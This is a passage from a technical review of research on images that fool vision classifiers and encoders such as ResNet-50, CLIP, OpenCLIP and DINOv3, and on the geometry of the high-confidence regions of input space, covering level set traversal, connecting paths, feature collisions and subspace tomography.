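On ResNet-50, the hill climb reached a median confidence of 98.0% but a mean of 79.5%, so the lower half of the classes must average only about 60%. It produced near-certain images for most classes but did much worse for a large minority. ViT-B/16 had no comparable group of low-confidence classes, and its median passed 95% after 13,700 queries. It was the easiest of the three networks to fool with either pixel method, though its accuracy on ordinary photographs is good. On LeNet, the hill climb reached 99.68% with about an eighth of the queries, but it had to change 21% of the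 much smaller canvas.

The developers also repeated the retraining test. They made 12,000 fooling images for each classifier, used 10,000 of them to train a 1,001st class, and searched again. The extended pixel search collapsed on ResNet-50, where its median confidence fell to 2.6%. The hill climb still reached 99.7% on the same retrained network. The mean confidences show that the collapse was an exception:

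| Search after retraining | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original budget | 71.4% | 55.0% | 65.7% |
| Pixels, extended budget | 92.4% | 16.1% | 99.9% |
| Hill climb from black | 78.4% | 82.5% | 99.99% |

The hill climb scored slightly higher after retraining than before, but it also used somewhat more queries, so retraining did not necessarily make the networks easier to fool. This retraining was also weaker than the one in 2014. The developers adjusted only the last layer, so the features that the hill climb had exploited remained in place. Retraining a whole modern network might offer more protection.

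SPOOF and SPOOK are both preprints. The SPOOF experiments used AlexNet (2012), ResNet-50 (2015) and ViT-B/16 (2020). They show that the problem also affects classifiers newer than AlexNet, including transformers, but they do not cover the best ImageNet classifiers of 2026.

### Similarity scores and class confidence

Many newer vision systems have no fixed list of classes. They rely on an encoder, a network that turns an image into a long list of numbers, its embedding. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, combines an image encoder g with a text encoder f. Its training brings the embeddings of a picture and its caption closer together. The score of image x for caption c is the cosine similarity

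s(x, c) = g(x) · f(c) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖f(c)‖)

A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the image and caption are unrelated. In practice, even a good match scores only about 0.3.

CLIP produces cosine similarities rather than probabilities. To get a confidence, one has to choose a list of captions, multiply each caption's similarity to the image by a scale factor and apply softmax. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.33 to "a photo of a goose" and 0.25 to each of 999 other captions. Without scaling, softmax gives "goose" a confidence of 0.1%. With a factor of 100, which is about what CLIP uses, the confidence is 75%. The goose caption has the same similarity and rank in both cases, so neither is enough to determine the confidence.

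Softmax also forces classes to compete, whereas a single image can be highly similar to many captions at once. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for such images. They chose a set of captions and maximised the lowest similarity among them, so that the image could not neglect any caption. They used three methods:

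- Gradient descent on the pixels, starting from a random image. The result looks much like noise.
- Evolution of the 7,056 numbers from which the decoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, builds a picture. This method doesn't need CLIP's weights.
- Gradient descent from an existing picture, with each pixel value allowed to move by at most 15 of 255 steps. The result still resembles the original picture but has visible artefacts.

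The team first targeted the titles of ten famous artworks. The artworks' similarities to their own titles were between 0.27 and 0.33. The image from the random start had a similarity of 0.54 or 0.55 to each of the ten titles, the altered picture 0.45 to 0.49, and the evolved image 0.32 to 0.38. In a second test, the team targeted 25 ImageNet classes. For 99.92% of the validation photographs of those classes, a single image from the random start was more similar to the photograph's caption than the photograph itself was. The same was true of 99.76% of the photographs for the altered picture and 97.92% for the evolved one. Such an image would rank above nearly every real photograph in an image search, but if it is equally similar to all 25 captions, softmax over those captions gives it a confidence of only 4% in each.

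Freiberger and colleagues attribute the effect to the "modality gap". CLIP keeps image embeddings and text embeddings in somewhat different regions, which limits how well any natural photograph can match its caption, but an unnatural image may get past this limit. To test this, they moved the two groups of embeddings towards each other. The existing images then outscored only 1.3% to 3.2% of the photographs, but new images made for the shifted model still outscored 39% to 63%, so the gap seems to account for part of the effect.

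As in the earlier experiments, retraining did not prevent new fooling images. The team trained CLIP to match noise and evolving fooling images to an "off-manifold" label. Noise and the original fooling image then scored low, but a newly evolved image scored about as high as the average ImageNet photograph. BLIP and SigLIP, two later models of the same family, were vulnerable to images made with the altered-picture method.

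### Nearly blank images that match a chosen target

Gupta and colleagues applied the hill climb to the encoders OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv3, which learns from images without captions. For each target, they started from a white canvas and tried 50,000 edits, each changing one of a pixel's three colour values. They kept an edit only if it raised the image's similarity to the target. For OpenCLIP, the targets were ImageNet captions such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel" and averaged captions of photographs from the Flickr30k collection. For DINOv3, which cannot process text, the target for each class was the average embedding of its 50 validation photographs. A search succeeded if the finished image was more similar to its own target than to the 999 others. The similarities in the table are means.

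| | OpenCLIP, ImageNet captions | OpenCLIP, Flickr30k captions | DINOv3, ImageNet averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target ranked first | 94.1% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| Target in the top five | 98.5% | 95.8% | 94.9% |
| Colour values edited | 0.29% | 0.28% | 0.61% |
| Similarity of the white canvas | 0.176 | 0.177 | −0.036 |
| Similarity of the edited canvas | 0.331 | 0.351 | 0.537 |
| Similarity of real photographs | 0.267 | 0.340 | 0.580 |

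An edit share of 0.29% means that about 440 of the 150,528 colour values were changed. The finished images look like white paper with a few coloured dots, but on OpenCLIP they match their captions better on average than real photographs do. On DINOv3 their mean similarity is lower than that of photographs, but their median is higher (0.637 against 0.610). A full run of 1,000 targets took two to three hours on one graphics processor.

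The dots have to be the right dots. When the team placed the same number of edits at random, the target ranked first in 0.1% of cases, which is what chance predicts for 1,000 targets. The canvas mattered as well. From a black canvas, the success rates were 35.3% and 19.6% for the two OpenCLIP tests and 69.4% for DINOv3. From a canvas of random noise they were 0.2% or lower. (SPOOF had worked best from black, somewhat more slowly from white and worst from random pixels.)

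The success rate also depended on the kind of target and the size of the encoder. For OpenCLIP on ImageNet, it was 94.1% when the target was a caption and 27.8% when the target was an image embedding. It was 96.5% on the smallest DINOv3 encoder, 85.8% on the middle one and 72.5% on the largest. Larger encoders may be harder to fool, or the hill climb may need more attempts on them.

Unlike many of the CPPN images from 2014, these images rarely transferred to other networks. DINOv3 ranked the target first for 0.6% of the images made for OpenCLIP, and OpenCLIP did so for 0.2% of those made for DINOv3. Even between two versions of OpenCLIP with different patch sizes, the rate was at most 1.1%. The images were also fragile. In a test with 64 ImageNet captions, ordinary JPEG compression cut the success rate from 93.8% to 14.1%, and cropping to the central 90% cut it to 4.7%. The scattered dots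 seem to depend on the details of one encoder, whereas a repeated CPPN pattern can contain features that several networks learned from the same photographs.

Gupta and colleagues then tested whether a dotted canvas is just a poor version of a photograph. They blended a white canvas into the dotted canvas in small steps, then blended the dotted canvas into a real photograph of the target, and measured each blend's similarity to the target. Similarity rose as the dots appeared, often dropped sharply as they mixed in the photograph, and recovered near the pure photograph. They concluded that dots and photographs reach the target by separate routes through the space of images.

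The two-pixel "edge" classifier shows the same pattern on the line between its two corner triangles. But a drop along a straight line does not rule out a curved path along which the score stays high. The dotted images also lose most of their effect under mild compression, so mixing in a photograph could weaken them similarly. The test shows that a blend of two high-scoring images can score low, but not how the high-scoring region is laid out.

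### Multimodal language models

Given an image and a question, a multimodal language model answers in words. No one appears to have published a search for unrecognisable images on the multimodal models that companies released in 2026. The closest recent work tests related problems.

*GHOST* (2025) searches for images that make a model report an absent object. It starts with a real photograph without the object and adjusts the photograph's CLIP embedding until the model's probability for the object passes a threshold. An image generator then produces a picture from the adjusted embedding. The method penalises embeddings that are far from the original photograph's or close to those of descriptions of the object. The resulting images are meant to look ordinary, so they are not fooling images.

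Anyone searching for fooling images on these models would also have to compare the answer for each image with the answers to the same question for a blank image and for no image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) discusses the finding that such models give confident and often correct answers to questions about an image when no image is present. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) cites evidence that they tend to say that objects are present and to rely on language when the visual evidence is weak. If a model answers "yes" to "Is there a goose?" for an image of static, the answer may come from the question alone.

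*Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) provides some evidence about how image encoders respond to noise, without searching for particular images. It tests eight encoders from the DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3 families on white noise, and reports that some directions in their internal features form a spatially coherent pattern although the noise contains none. This means that static is not a neutral input for these encoders. But the pattern is not a class label or a confidence score, and the test does not show that any particular frame of noise would match "goose".

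### How the search method shapes the results

One successful search proves that the superlevel set contains at least one unrecognisable image, but a failed search doesn't prove that it contains none. In 2014 the pixel search reached a median confidence of only 21.6% on AlexNet, while the later repetition, with an extended budget, reached a mean of 93.8%. The 2014 figure was low mostly because the search was short, so it is weak evidence that AlexNet seldom gives high confidence to static.

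The same caution applies to the noise canvases on which the SPOOK hill climb failed. The gradient search of Freiberger and colleagues also started from a random image, and on CLIP it found an image that outscored nearly all photographs. The extended pixel search started from noise and averaged 99.1% confidence on ViT-B/16. These searches used different networks and scores, so their results do not prove that OpenCLIP or DINOv3 gives high scores to images that look like noise. But they make it likely that the failure was due more to the hill climb than to the encoders.

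The search method also affects what the images look like. CPPNs produce symmetrical and repetitive patterns, hill climbs produce dots on an empty background, and gradient ascent produces blurred fragments of objects or something close to static. Pattichis and colleagues found static for the same digit classes for which earlier methods had found digit-like pictures. The variety of images that one method finds also doesn't show how many kinds the set contains. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, separate runs found different patterns for the same breeds of small dog, but repeatedly found similar ones for the digits 9, 6 and 2.

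The two-pixel classifier allows an exact comparison between the images a search finds and the full set. Suppose a hill climb starts from the black image (0, 0). At each step it gives one randomly chosen pixel a random brightness, keeps the change if the confidence in "edge" rises, and stops when the confidence reaches 0.9975. At that point the two pixels differ by at least 0.8. In about 79% of runs, one pixel is still black, because the search usually succeeds by brightening the other. With 256 brightness levels, only about 4% of all images with confidence of at least 0.9975 contain a black pixel. Someone who saw only the results of these runs would wrongly conclude that a confident "edge" usually needs one.

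## How far the set extends and how its parts connect

The searches described so far find individual images but do not show whether they belong to one connected region or to many scattered ones. If the images are connected, someone could turn an image of a goose into one of a terrier in small steps without ever lowering the classifier's confidence in "goose". Several teams have looked for such paths since 2018, and one has estimated how widely the set for a class spreads through the input space.

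### Moving at constant confidence

Suppose that pixel values can vary continuously. The gradient of the confidence at an image is a list with one number for each pixel value, and it points in the direction in which the confidence rises fastest. A very small step at a right angle to the gradient leaves the confidence unchanged. To see why, take any smooth path γ(t) that stays inside the level set, so that f(γ(t)) = p for every t. Differentiating both sides gives

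∇f(γ(t)) · γ′(t) = 0

The direction of travel γ′(t) is therefore perpendicular to the gradient at every point of the path.

An image with d values can change in d independent directions, and keeping the confidence constant rules out only one of them, the direction of the gradient. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a level set has d − 1 dimensions if f is continuously differentiable and its gradient is never zero on the set. For a 224-by-224 colour image, that is 150,527 dimensions out of 150,528. For the two-pixel "edge" classifier it is one, so the level sets consist of line segments, and brightening both pixels equally moves the image along a segment.

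Rounding creates an exception. Once the leading logit is ahead by roughly 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly 1, so the images with that stored value can fill a region of full dimension.

A linear score shows how to approach a target without changing the output. Let the score be 3x₁ + 4x₂, so that the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. The starting point (2, 1) has a score of 10, and the target is (0, 0), with a score of 0. The direct step to the target is (−2, −1). Its component along the gradient is

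((−2)(3) + (−1)(4)) / (3² + 4²) × (3, 4) = −0.4 × (3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6)

Removing this component leaves the step (−0.8, 0.6), which leads to (1.2, 1.6). The score there is 3.6 + 6.4 = 10, the same as at the start. No other point with a score of 10 is closer to the target, but the distance has fallen only from 2.24 to 2.

Giving up one direction of movement usually reduces progress very little in a space with 150,528 dimensions, because a randomly chosen step has only about 1/√150,528, or 0.26%, of its length along any given direction. In two dimensions, giving up one direction removes most of the progress.

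### Level Set Traversal

Balasubramanian and colleagues' method, Level Set Traversal (LST), applies this calculation repeatedly to a neural network. It needs a source image, such as a goose, and a target image of another class, such as a terrier. The current image x is at first the source. Each round of the algorithm has these steps:

1. Compute Δx, the difference between the target and x.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss −ln f_y(x), where y is the class of the source. This gradient is parallel to the gradient of the confidence but points the opposite way.
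3. Compute c = (g · Δx)/‖g‖², which measures how much of Δx lies along g.
4. Remove that part and take a small fraction of the rest: Δx⊥ = η(Δx − cg), with η = 0.01.
5. Compute a correction against g, which raises the confidence, and limit it to ε = 0.002 for each pixel value.
6. Add the step and the correction to x.
7. If the new confidence is more than δ = 0.2 below that of the source, stop and return the previous image. Otherwise continue, for up to 400 rounds.

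The correction in step 5 is necessary because a network's gradient changes from place to place, so even a finite step perpendicular to it can lower the confidence. The method also averages the corrections over successive rounds to smooth them. The root-mean-square (RMS) difference between the final image and the target, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, was 0.093 without any correction and 0.008 with the usual one. A correction ten times smaller than usual gave a difference of 0.007.

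If the perpendicular restriction did not slow progress, each round would close 1% of the remaining gap, and 100 rounds would shrink the gap to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its size. The RMS difference measured on a normally trained ResNet-50 fell at almost exactly this rate, from 0.141 after 100 rounds to 0.052 after 200 and 0.019 after 300. Preserving the network's confidence in the source class therefore hardly slows the approach to a picture of something else.

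### Results on ImageNet

In their main test, Balasubramanian and colleagues used about 1,000 ImageNet photographs as sources, each with five random targets from other classes. They tested ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, each in a normal version and an adversarially trained version, which was trained to give an image the same label even when every pixel value changes by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

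"Path confidence" in the table is the average confidence in the source class along the straight line from the source image to the final image. "Triangle confidence" is the average over the triangle whose corners are the source image and two of its final images.

| | ResNet-50, normal | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | DeiT-S, normal | DeiT-S, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMS difference from target | 0.008 | 0.029 | 0.011 | 0.046 |
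| Largest difference in any value | 0.046 | 0.746 | 0.116 | 0.821 |
| Perceptual distance (LPIPS) | 0.002 | 0.057 | 0.024 | 0.219 |
| Confidence of the source | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Path confidence | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Triangle confidence | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

LPIPS estimates how different two images look to people by comparing their features in a network, here AlexNet. On the normal ResNet-50, the final image differs from its target by about 2 of 255 brightness steps on average, and people can hardly tell them apart. On the adversarially trained DeiT-S, traces of the source remain visible, but the final image looks much more like the target than the source.

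The name "level set" is slightly loose here, because LST allows confidence to fall by up to 0.2 and the correction can also raise it. On the normal DeiT-S, average confidence was higher along the paths than at the source images. The images LST finds belong to a superlevel set with a threshold a little below the source's confidence.

The published algorithm has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. This matters little for the normal ResNet-50, because the target is a valid photograph and every value in the final image is typically within 0.046 of it, which limits any overshoot to about 12 of 255 steps. For the adversarially trained networks, the corresponding bound is too loose to rule out larger overshoots, even though the RMS differences are small.

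### Straight arms and the space between them

LST takes a curved path from the source image x_s to the final image x_end, but all the images on the straight line between them, (1 − α)x_s + αx_end with α between 0 and 1, also tend to keep a high confidence in the source class. The confidence falls rapidly even slightly past x_end.

On the normal ResNet-50, x_end is the target plus a faint pattern. The straight path is therefore a cross-fade between two photographs, with the pattern growing stronger as the target appears. People might accept "goose" for the early blends, but they disagree with the network later in the fade, when the goose has almost gone.

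A set is star-like if it has a centre from which the straight line to any other member stays inside the set. Balasubramanian and colleagues say the superlevel sets have a star-like substructure, with the source at the centre and the final images at the tips of the arms. They suggest there may be as many arms as images in all the other classes.

The tests covered five arms for each source, so they do not establish that every member of the set lies on an arm. A set made of star-like pieces also need not be star-like as a whole. For example, the two corner triangles of the two-pixel "edge" classifier are each star-like because they are convex, but no straight high-confidence path connects them.

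The triangle test checks whether the space between two arms also belongs to the set. For each source, the team took all ten pairs of final images and sampled 66 points in each triangle, on an evenly spaced grid with 11 points to a side. Of these points, 21 lie on the two arms. If those 21 average 0.96 on the normal ResNet-50, as the arms do, the other 45 must average about 0.37 to give the overall average of 0.56.

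A separate test on 500 images shows where the gaps are:

| Rounds of LST | RMS difference from target | Path confidence | Triangle confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.999 | 0.910 |
| 200 | 0.052 | 0.996 | 0.702 |
| 300 | 0.019 | 0.985 | 0.611 |
| 400 | 0.008 | 0.960 | 0.564 |

After 100 rounds, the traversal has covered about 63% of the distance from the source to the target, and nearly all the images between the arms still have high confidence. As the arms get longer, the share of high-confidence images in the triangles between them falls. The set is broad around the source and narrow near the targets.

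The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has higher triangle confidence (0.83) than the normal network, and the difference in arm length does not explain this. Its final images stop further from their targets, and shorter arms alone would raise the confidence. But after 200 rounds the normal network's images were even further from their targets (an RMS difference of 0.052, compared with 0.029), and its triangle confidence was still only 0.70. For DeiT-S, the effect of adversarial training is unclear because the adversarially trained version has lower confidence even on its own sources.

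The structure of ReLU networks partly explains the long arms. Inside one linear region a logit has a constant gradient, so any step perpendicular to that gradient keeps the logit fixed. If a straight path crosses n regions, each region adds one condition, and the directions that satisfy all of them typically form a space of d − n dimensions. With d = 150,528, a path across 1,000 regions would still leave 149,528 independent directions in which that logit stays constant. This count shows that many such directions exist, but not that any of them leads to a terrier.

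### The end images as adversarial examples

A sceptic could object that LST is only a longer way to produce adversarial examples. The terrier-like "goose" is an adversarial example relative to the terrier photograph, and an ordinary attack on that photograph could have produced something similar.

In the linear example, the two methods reach the same point. An attack that starts at the target (0, 0) and moves along the gradient until the score reaches 10 arrives at 0.4 × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6), where the traversal from (2, 1) also ended. The objection is therefore largely right about the end images on a normal network. Their existence adds little to what researchers already knew about adversarial examples.

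Balasubramanian and colleagues reply that the connecting paths differ. They took 1,000 pairs of photographs from different classes and used a standard attack to alter the first photograph so that it received the second's label. They then measured the normal ResNet-50's confidence in that label along the straight line between the altered photograph and the unaltered second one. The median confidence was high at both ends but fell almost to zero in between. It stayed close to 1 throughout on the lines between sources and LST images.

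This is good evidence that LST finds a faint pattern that standard attacks miss, one that keeps confidence high along the entire cross-fade. It doesn't show that standard adversarial examples lie in a separate part of the superlevel set, because a curved path could avoid the low-confidence images on the straight one.

### Paths around a barrier

Bent paths exist in the cases where researchers have looked for them. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) used GoogLeNet and pairs of images that it assigned to the same class with almost no loss. They blended each pair, A and C, along a straight line and found the blend B with the highest loss. They then changed B to lower its loss, allowing only changes at right angles to the line from A to C, and called the result B′. The new path runs straight from A to B′ and then straight from B′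 to C.

For two photographs of jackfruit, one repair kept the loss below 0.001 (a confidence above 0.999) along the path, apart from small bumps that further repairs could remove. B′ was almost indistinguishable from B, with a largest change of 1% to 5% of the image's maximum pixel value.

Vrabel and colleagues then paired a photograph of a golf ball with a photograph of a revolver that they had altered until GoogLeNet labelled it "golf ball". The first repair left considerable loss barriers on both segments, so they had to repeat the procedure on each. The resulting path has more bends but also keeps the loss low. Standard adversarial examples can therefore be connected to real photographs of the class they are assigned to, even when the loss rises along the straight line between them.

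Confidence often dips along the straight line between two ordinary photographs of the same class, but it dips much further between a photograph and an adversarial example. Among 5,000 pairs of real photographs, the median peak loss along the line was 1.79, or a confidence of about 17%. Among 5,000 pairs of a real photograph and an adversarial example, it was 5.99, or about 0.25%. Compared with the less confident end of each line, confidence fell by a median factor of 1.6 for real pairs and 200 for adversarial ones.

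A further experiment, relevant to fooling images, used two generated images that GoogLeNet labelled "golf ball" with practically zero loss. One partly resembled a golf ball, and the other contained only fine patterns or noise with no obvious content. A path connected the two images after one repair. A bent path might also connect dotted canvases to photographs, although the straight blends between them lose similarity.

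Vrabel and colleagues found a path for every pair they tried. They also measured the barriers on straight lines between thousands of pairs, but they do not report how often repairs succeed on a sample of that size. Even if every repair succeeded, a finite number of pairs could not prove that the whole set is connected.

Percolation theory, the study of when randomly filled cells in a grid link up, gives a general reason to expect connections. The input space can be divided into cubes so small that the network's output is nearly constant inside each one. If each cube independently had a probability of 0.001 of producing a given output, a square in a two-dimensional grid would have on average 0.004 neighbours with that output. A cube in 150,528 dimensions has 301,056 neighbours, of which about 301 would match, so isolated cubes would be rare.

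The team presents the result as a conjecture with a proof sketch, because neighbouring cubes in a real network are not independent. The conjecture concerns networks with random weights as the number of dimensions grows. The team also found a four-segment path between two synthetic images in an untrained ResNet-18 for 32-by-32 images, which suggests that connections do not require training. They searched for suitable images for the ends of a path on an untrained GoogLeNet but did not find any.

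### Different images with identical logits

In the earlier *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found very different images that share an output by calculating them directly instead of following a path. They built a classifier that can be run backwards and that maps each image to as many numbers as the image has values. For an image with 150,528 values, the first 1,000 output numbers are the logits. The other 149,528, which Jacobsen and colleagues call nuisance variables, do not affect the label.

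They ran the network on two photographs, combined the logits of the first with the nuisance variables of the second, and ran the network backwards on the combination. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the logits of the first, and therefore the same confidence and all the same class probabilities. Matching every logit is a much stricter condition than belonging to the same level set. The classifier's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 24.7% for ResNet-50, so the result was not due to unusually poor accuracy.

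Ordinary networks cannot be run backwards, but a search can find approximate matches. For ResNet-152, Jacobsen and colleagues changed one image to minimize the squared difference between its logits and those of another. ResNet-152 proved just as vulnerable as invertible networks, so the effect probably does not depend on invertibility. Pairs of different images that produce nearly equal values inside a network are called feature collisions. Model metamers are made in a similar way, by matching the values in inner layers.

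Jacobsen and colleagues tested a network on an artificial task where the correct answer is known exactly, so identifying errors doesn't depend on human judgment. The inputs were points in 100 dimensions on two spheres, with radii of 1 and 10, and the network had to tell which sphere a point came from. It reached 100% accuracy, but the researchers found planes through the space in which they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

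They attribute such failures to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding features that predict the label but not for using all of them. To test this, they gave each MNIST training digit one extra pixel whose position revealed the class. A standard ResNet made no errors on such images. Without the extra pixel, its error rate rose to 73.8%, although the digits looked the same.

Jacobsen and colleagues also proposed a remedy. They trained a second classifier to predict the label from the nuisance variables, and trained the main network to make that impossible. On MNIST, exchanging nuisance variables then changed a digit's style but no longer its identity. In the extra-pixel test, the invertible network's error rate fell from 57.1% to 34.7%, which is still high. They tested the remedy only on digits, so it is unknown whether it would work on ImageNet.

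### Changed digits within a certified distance

If there is no limit on how much an image may change, finding a different-looking image with the same label is easy. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this case "trivial", since any misclassified image will do. For example, an 8 that a network misclassifies as a 3 already has the same label as every correctly classified 3. LST doesn't limit the change either, so its contribution is reaching nearly any chosen target image, at a chosen confidence and along a path.

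Tramèr and colleagues looked for images close to an original that people would assign to a different class. Their "invariance attack" on MNIST finds the closest training digit of another class after small shifts and rotations, then changes the original to be more like it. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the new image agreed on a new digit.

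One of the networks they tested came with a proof that, for 87% of test digits, its label could not change as long as no pixel value changed by more than 0.4. The network's labels matched people's on 60% of the digits that a program altered within that limit, and on 12% of those the team altered by hand. The proof was correct, but the region where it guaranteed a constant label included images that people no longer saw as the same digit.

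A distance of 0.4 is very large for black-and-white digits, because it allows a black pixel to rise to 0.4 and a white one to fall to 0.6. But a smaller limit does not solve the problem, because one small enough to exclude every change of meaning also excludes many harmless changes, such as a shift of the whole digit, and the network may still be too sensitive to those.

Avoiding both errors requires a measure of distance that places every image of the same class closer than any image of a different class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Both their digits and the fuller triangles of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 suggest that protection against small changes can enlarge a class's region past the point where people would change the label. The digits are stronger evidence because people labelled each image.

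### Random slices through the input space

These methods start from chosen pairs of images and explore the space between them. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) instead measures how much of the input space the set for a class takes up. Its method, subspace tomography, tests how often random slices of that space intersect the set.

In three-dimensional space, a random line almost always meets a given plane, but two random lines almost never meet. More generally, flat spaces with dimensions a and b usually meet in D-dimensional space if a + b is at least D. So if random slices need d dimensions to hit an unknown flat space reliably, that space must have about D − d dimensions.

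To apply this to a network, Fort and colleagues choose a training photograph X₀ from a class other than the target. They pick d random directions, perpendicular to one another, as the rows of a matrix M, so that every image in the slice has the form

X = X₀ + θM

where θ is a list of d numbers. A gradient search then adjusts only θ to raise the confidence in the target class. They repeat the search ten times for each d, with new directions and a new photograph, and fit a curve to the highest confidences. The value of d at which the curve reaches 50% is the critical slice dimension, and D − d is their estimate of the set's "effective dimension".

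CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. For a ResNet with more than 90% accuracy, the effective dimension exceeded 3,000 for all ten classes. A random slice with fewer than 72 dimensions was therefore enough to find an image that the network assigned to the target class with 50% confidence. By the same definition, the CIFAR-10 photographs of one class have an effective dimension of about 4.5. Another common measure, the number of principal components that account for 90% of the variation in a class, gives about 98. On either measure, the region that the network assigns to a class has far more dimensions than the photographs it learned from.

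### Extent as seen from a starting point

If the classifier is continuous, the superlevel set in this experiment has all 3,072 dimensions, so an effective dimension of 3,000 does not mean that 72 directions of movement are missing from it. The set contains the images with a confidence strictly above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an image with a confidence of 0.6 has a small ball of images around it that are all above 0.5 too. The set is therefore open, and any nonempty open set has full dimension, however small it is.

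Fort and colleagues measure how wide the set looks from X₀. They project it onto a sphere around X₀, as an observer might project a distant object onto the sky, and define the effective dimension as w². The Gaussian width w is the average, over random directions g, of the largest value of g · x for any point x in the projection. If w is less than about √(D − d), a theorem by Yehoram Gordon gives a lower limit on the probability that a d-dimensional slice misses the set:

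P(miss) ≥ 1 − 3.5 exp(−(√(D − d) − w)²/18)

When slices stop missing the set, w must be close to √(D − d), so w² is close to D − d. The resulting estimate of 3,000 treats the change from misses to hits as sharp. Without that assumption, if half of all 72-dimensional slices hit the set, the inequality guarantees only that w² is at least about 2,400.

For example, a ball of radius r whose centre is at distance R from X₀ has an effective dimension of about D(r/R)². With D = 3,072, a ball with a radius of R/10 has an effective dimension of only 31, although its ordinary dimension is 3,072. For an effective dimension of 3,000, the radius would have to be 98.8% of R, so that the ball's surface almost touches X₀. The effective dimension therefore depends on the starting point X₀, and Fort and colleagues average over many starting points. They report that choosing X₀ from other kinds of images made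 no difference.

A high effective dimension also does not necessarily mean that the classifier is faulty. A linear classifier with two classes divides the unbounded input space into two halves, and almost any line through a point in one half eventually enters the other. One-dimensional slices are therefore enough to reach either class, so each class has nearly the full effective dimension, even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

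The lack of limits on pixel values matters in this argument, and the description of subspace tomography includes no step that keeps them in range. With the two-pixel "edge" classifier and unlimited pixel values, almost every line drawn from the grey image (0.5, 0.5) in a random direction reaches an image with a confidence of 0.5 or more in "edge". Within the square of valid images, a line reaches one only if it brightens one pixel without brightening the other, which is true of half of all directions.

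The theorem of Hein and colleagues adds to the concern for the CIFAR-10 networks, because ReLU networks tend to assign high confidence to some class far outside the valid range of pixel values. However, a search that starts from a real photograph may reach 50% confidence before any pixel value leaves that range. It is unknown how much the published dimensions would fall if every image had to be valid.

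The slices may also contain ordinary adversarial examples of X₀. If the network is roughly linear near X₀, the smallest change that gives X₀ the target label is only √(3,072/72), or about 6.5, times as long inside a random 72-dimensional slice as in the full space. If the change in the full space is very small, the one inside the slice may still leave the photograph recognisable. The measurement shows that most low-dimensional slices contain images the network assigns to the class, but it does not by itself show what those images look like.

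### Effects of training, width and ensembles

Comparisons between networks are less sensitive to these problems, because the same method applies to every network. Fort and colleagues trained ResNets on between 250 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images until each network labelled its own training images perfectly. Classes had a higher effective dimension in networks trained on more images. The networks with the smallest training sets had values far below 3,072. Adding altered copies of the images to the full training set raised the dimension further.

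Wider networks, which have more units in each layer, also had higher-dimensional classes. Training on random labels made the classes lower-dimensional. A network can memorise an arbitrary label for each training photograph, but a slice then needs many more dimensions to hit a class. Such a network cannot generalise, because random labels have no pattern that applies to new photographs.

Across many networks, a higher effective dimension correlated with better resistance to added noise and to 15 common kinds of image corruption. A larger set is not necessarily worse, because a network that recognises geese in blurred, dark and noisy pictures has to assign more of the input space to "goose" than one that recognises only its training photographs. Fort and colleagues suggest that additional training images may join separate regions, but slices cannot test this because they do not show whether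 two hits belong to the same region.

The dimension did not rise steadily during training. Confident images became hard to find after a little training, and the classes widened again only later. The team does not explain what caused this.

All the networks in these studies, including the vision transformers, use designs from about 2021 or earlier. No one appears to have published LST or subspace tomography measurements of a classifier released in 2025 or 2026. The sizes reported here may not hold for current systems, particularly encoders such as CLIP, whose confidence depends on the list of captions.

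Ensembles were an exception to the link between accuracy and size. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks and is usually more accurate than its members, but its classes had a lower effective dimension. For small ensembles, the critical slice dimension grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks, so if one network needed slices with 70 dimensions, three would need about 210. Geometry predicts this growth for the overlap of several sets with unrelated orientations.

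Even then, three networks would leave an effective dimension of about 2,860 out of 3,072. Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary search is consistent with such an overlap, because it found high-confidence images for many classes even when it had to raise the average confidence of three networks.

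## Counting and sampling images by the score they receive

Subspace tomography estimates how wide a class's set looks from a photograph, but it does not count the images in the set or show what most of them look like. Both tasks require a reference distribution. Liu and colleagues give every possible grid of pixel values the same weight, while *BAYES-TREX* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives more weight to images that are likely under a model of the data.

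### Why random draws miss rare scores

The obvious way to count images by score is to draw them at random, run the classifier on each and make a histogram of the scores. This works for common scores. Estimating a share q of the input space to within about 10% of its value takes roughly 100/q random images, so a share of 1% takes 10,000 images and one in a billion takes a hundred billion.

In images with many pixels, the interesting scores can be far rarer than that. Suppose the score is the average brightness of a 28-by-28 greyscale image, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random pixels average 0.5, and the average of 784 of them has a standard deviation of about 0.01. The probability that a random image averages 0.25 or less is roughly 10^−140. A typical MNIST digit is mostly black and averages well below 0.25, so a histogram of random images would never reach the scores of real digits.

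Physicists have long had the same problem. *Machine Learning the Density of States* (Weigel, Riedel and Zierenberg, 2024) gives the example of a material in the middle of a phase transition, whose mixed states are "practically invisible in standard Monte Carlo simulations". Liu and colleagues took their method from physics.

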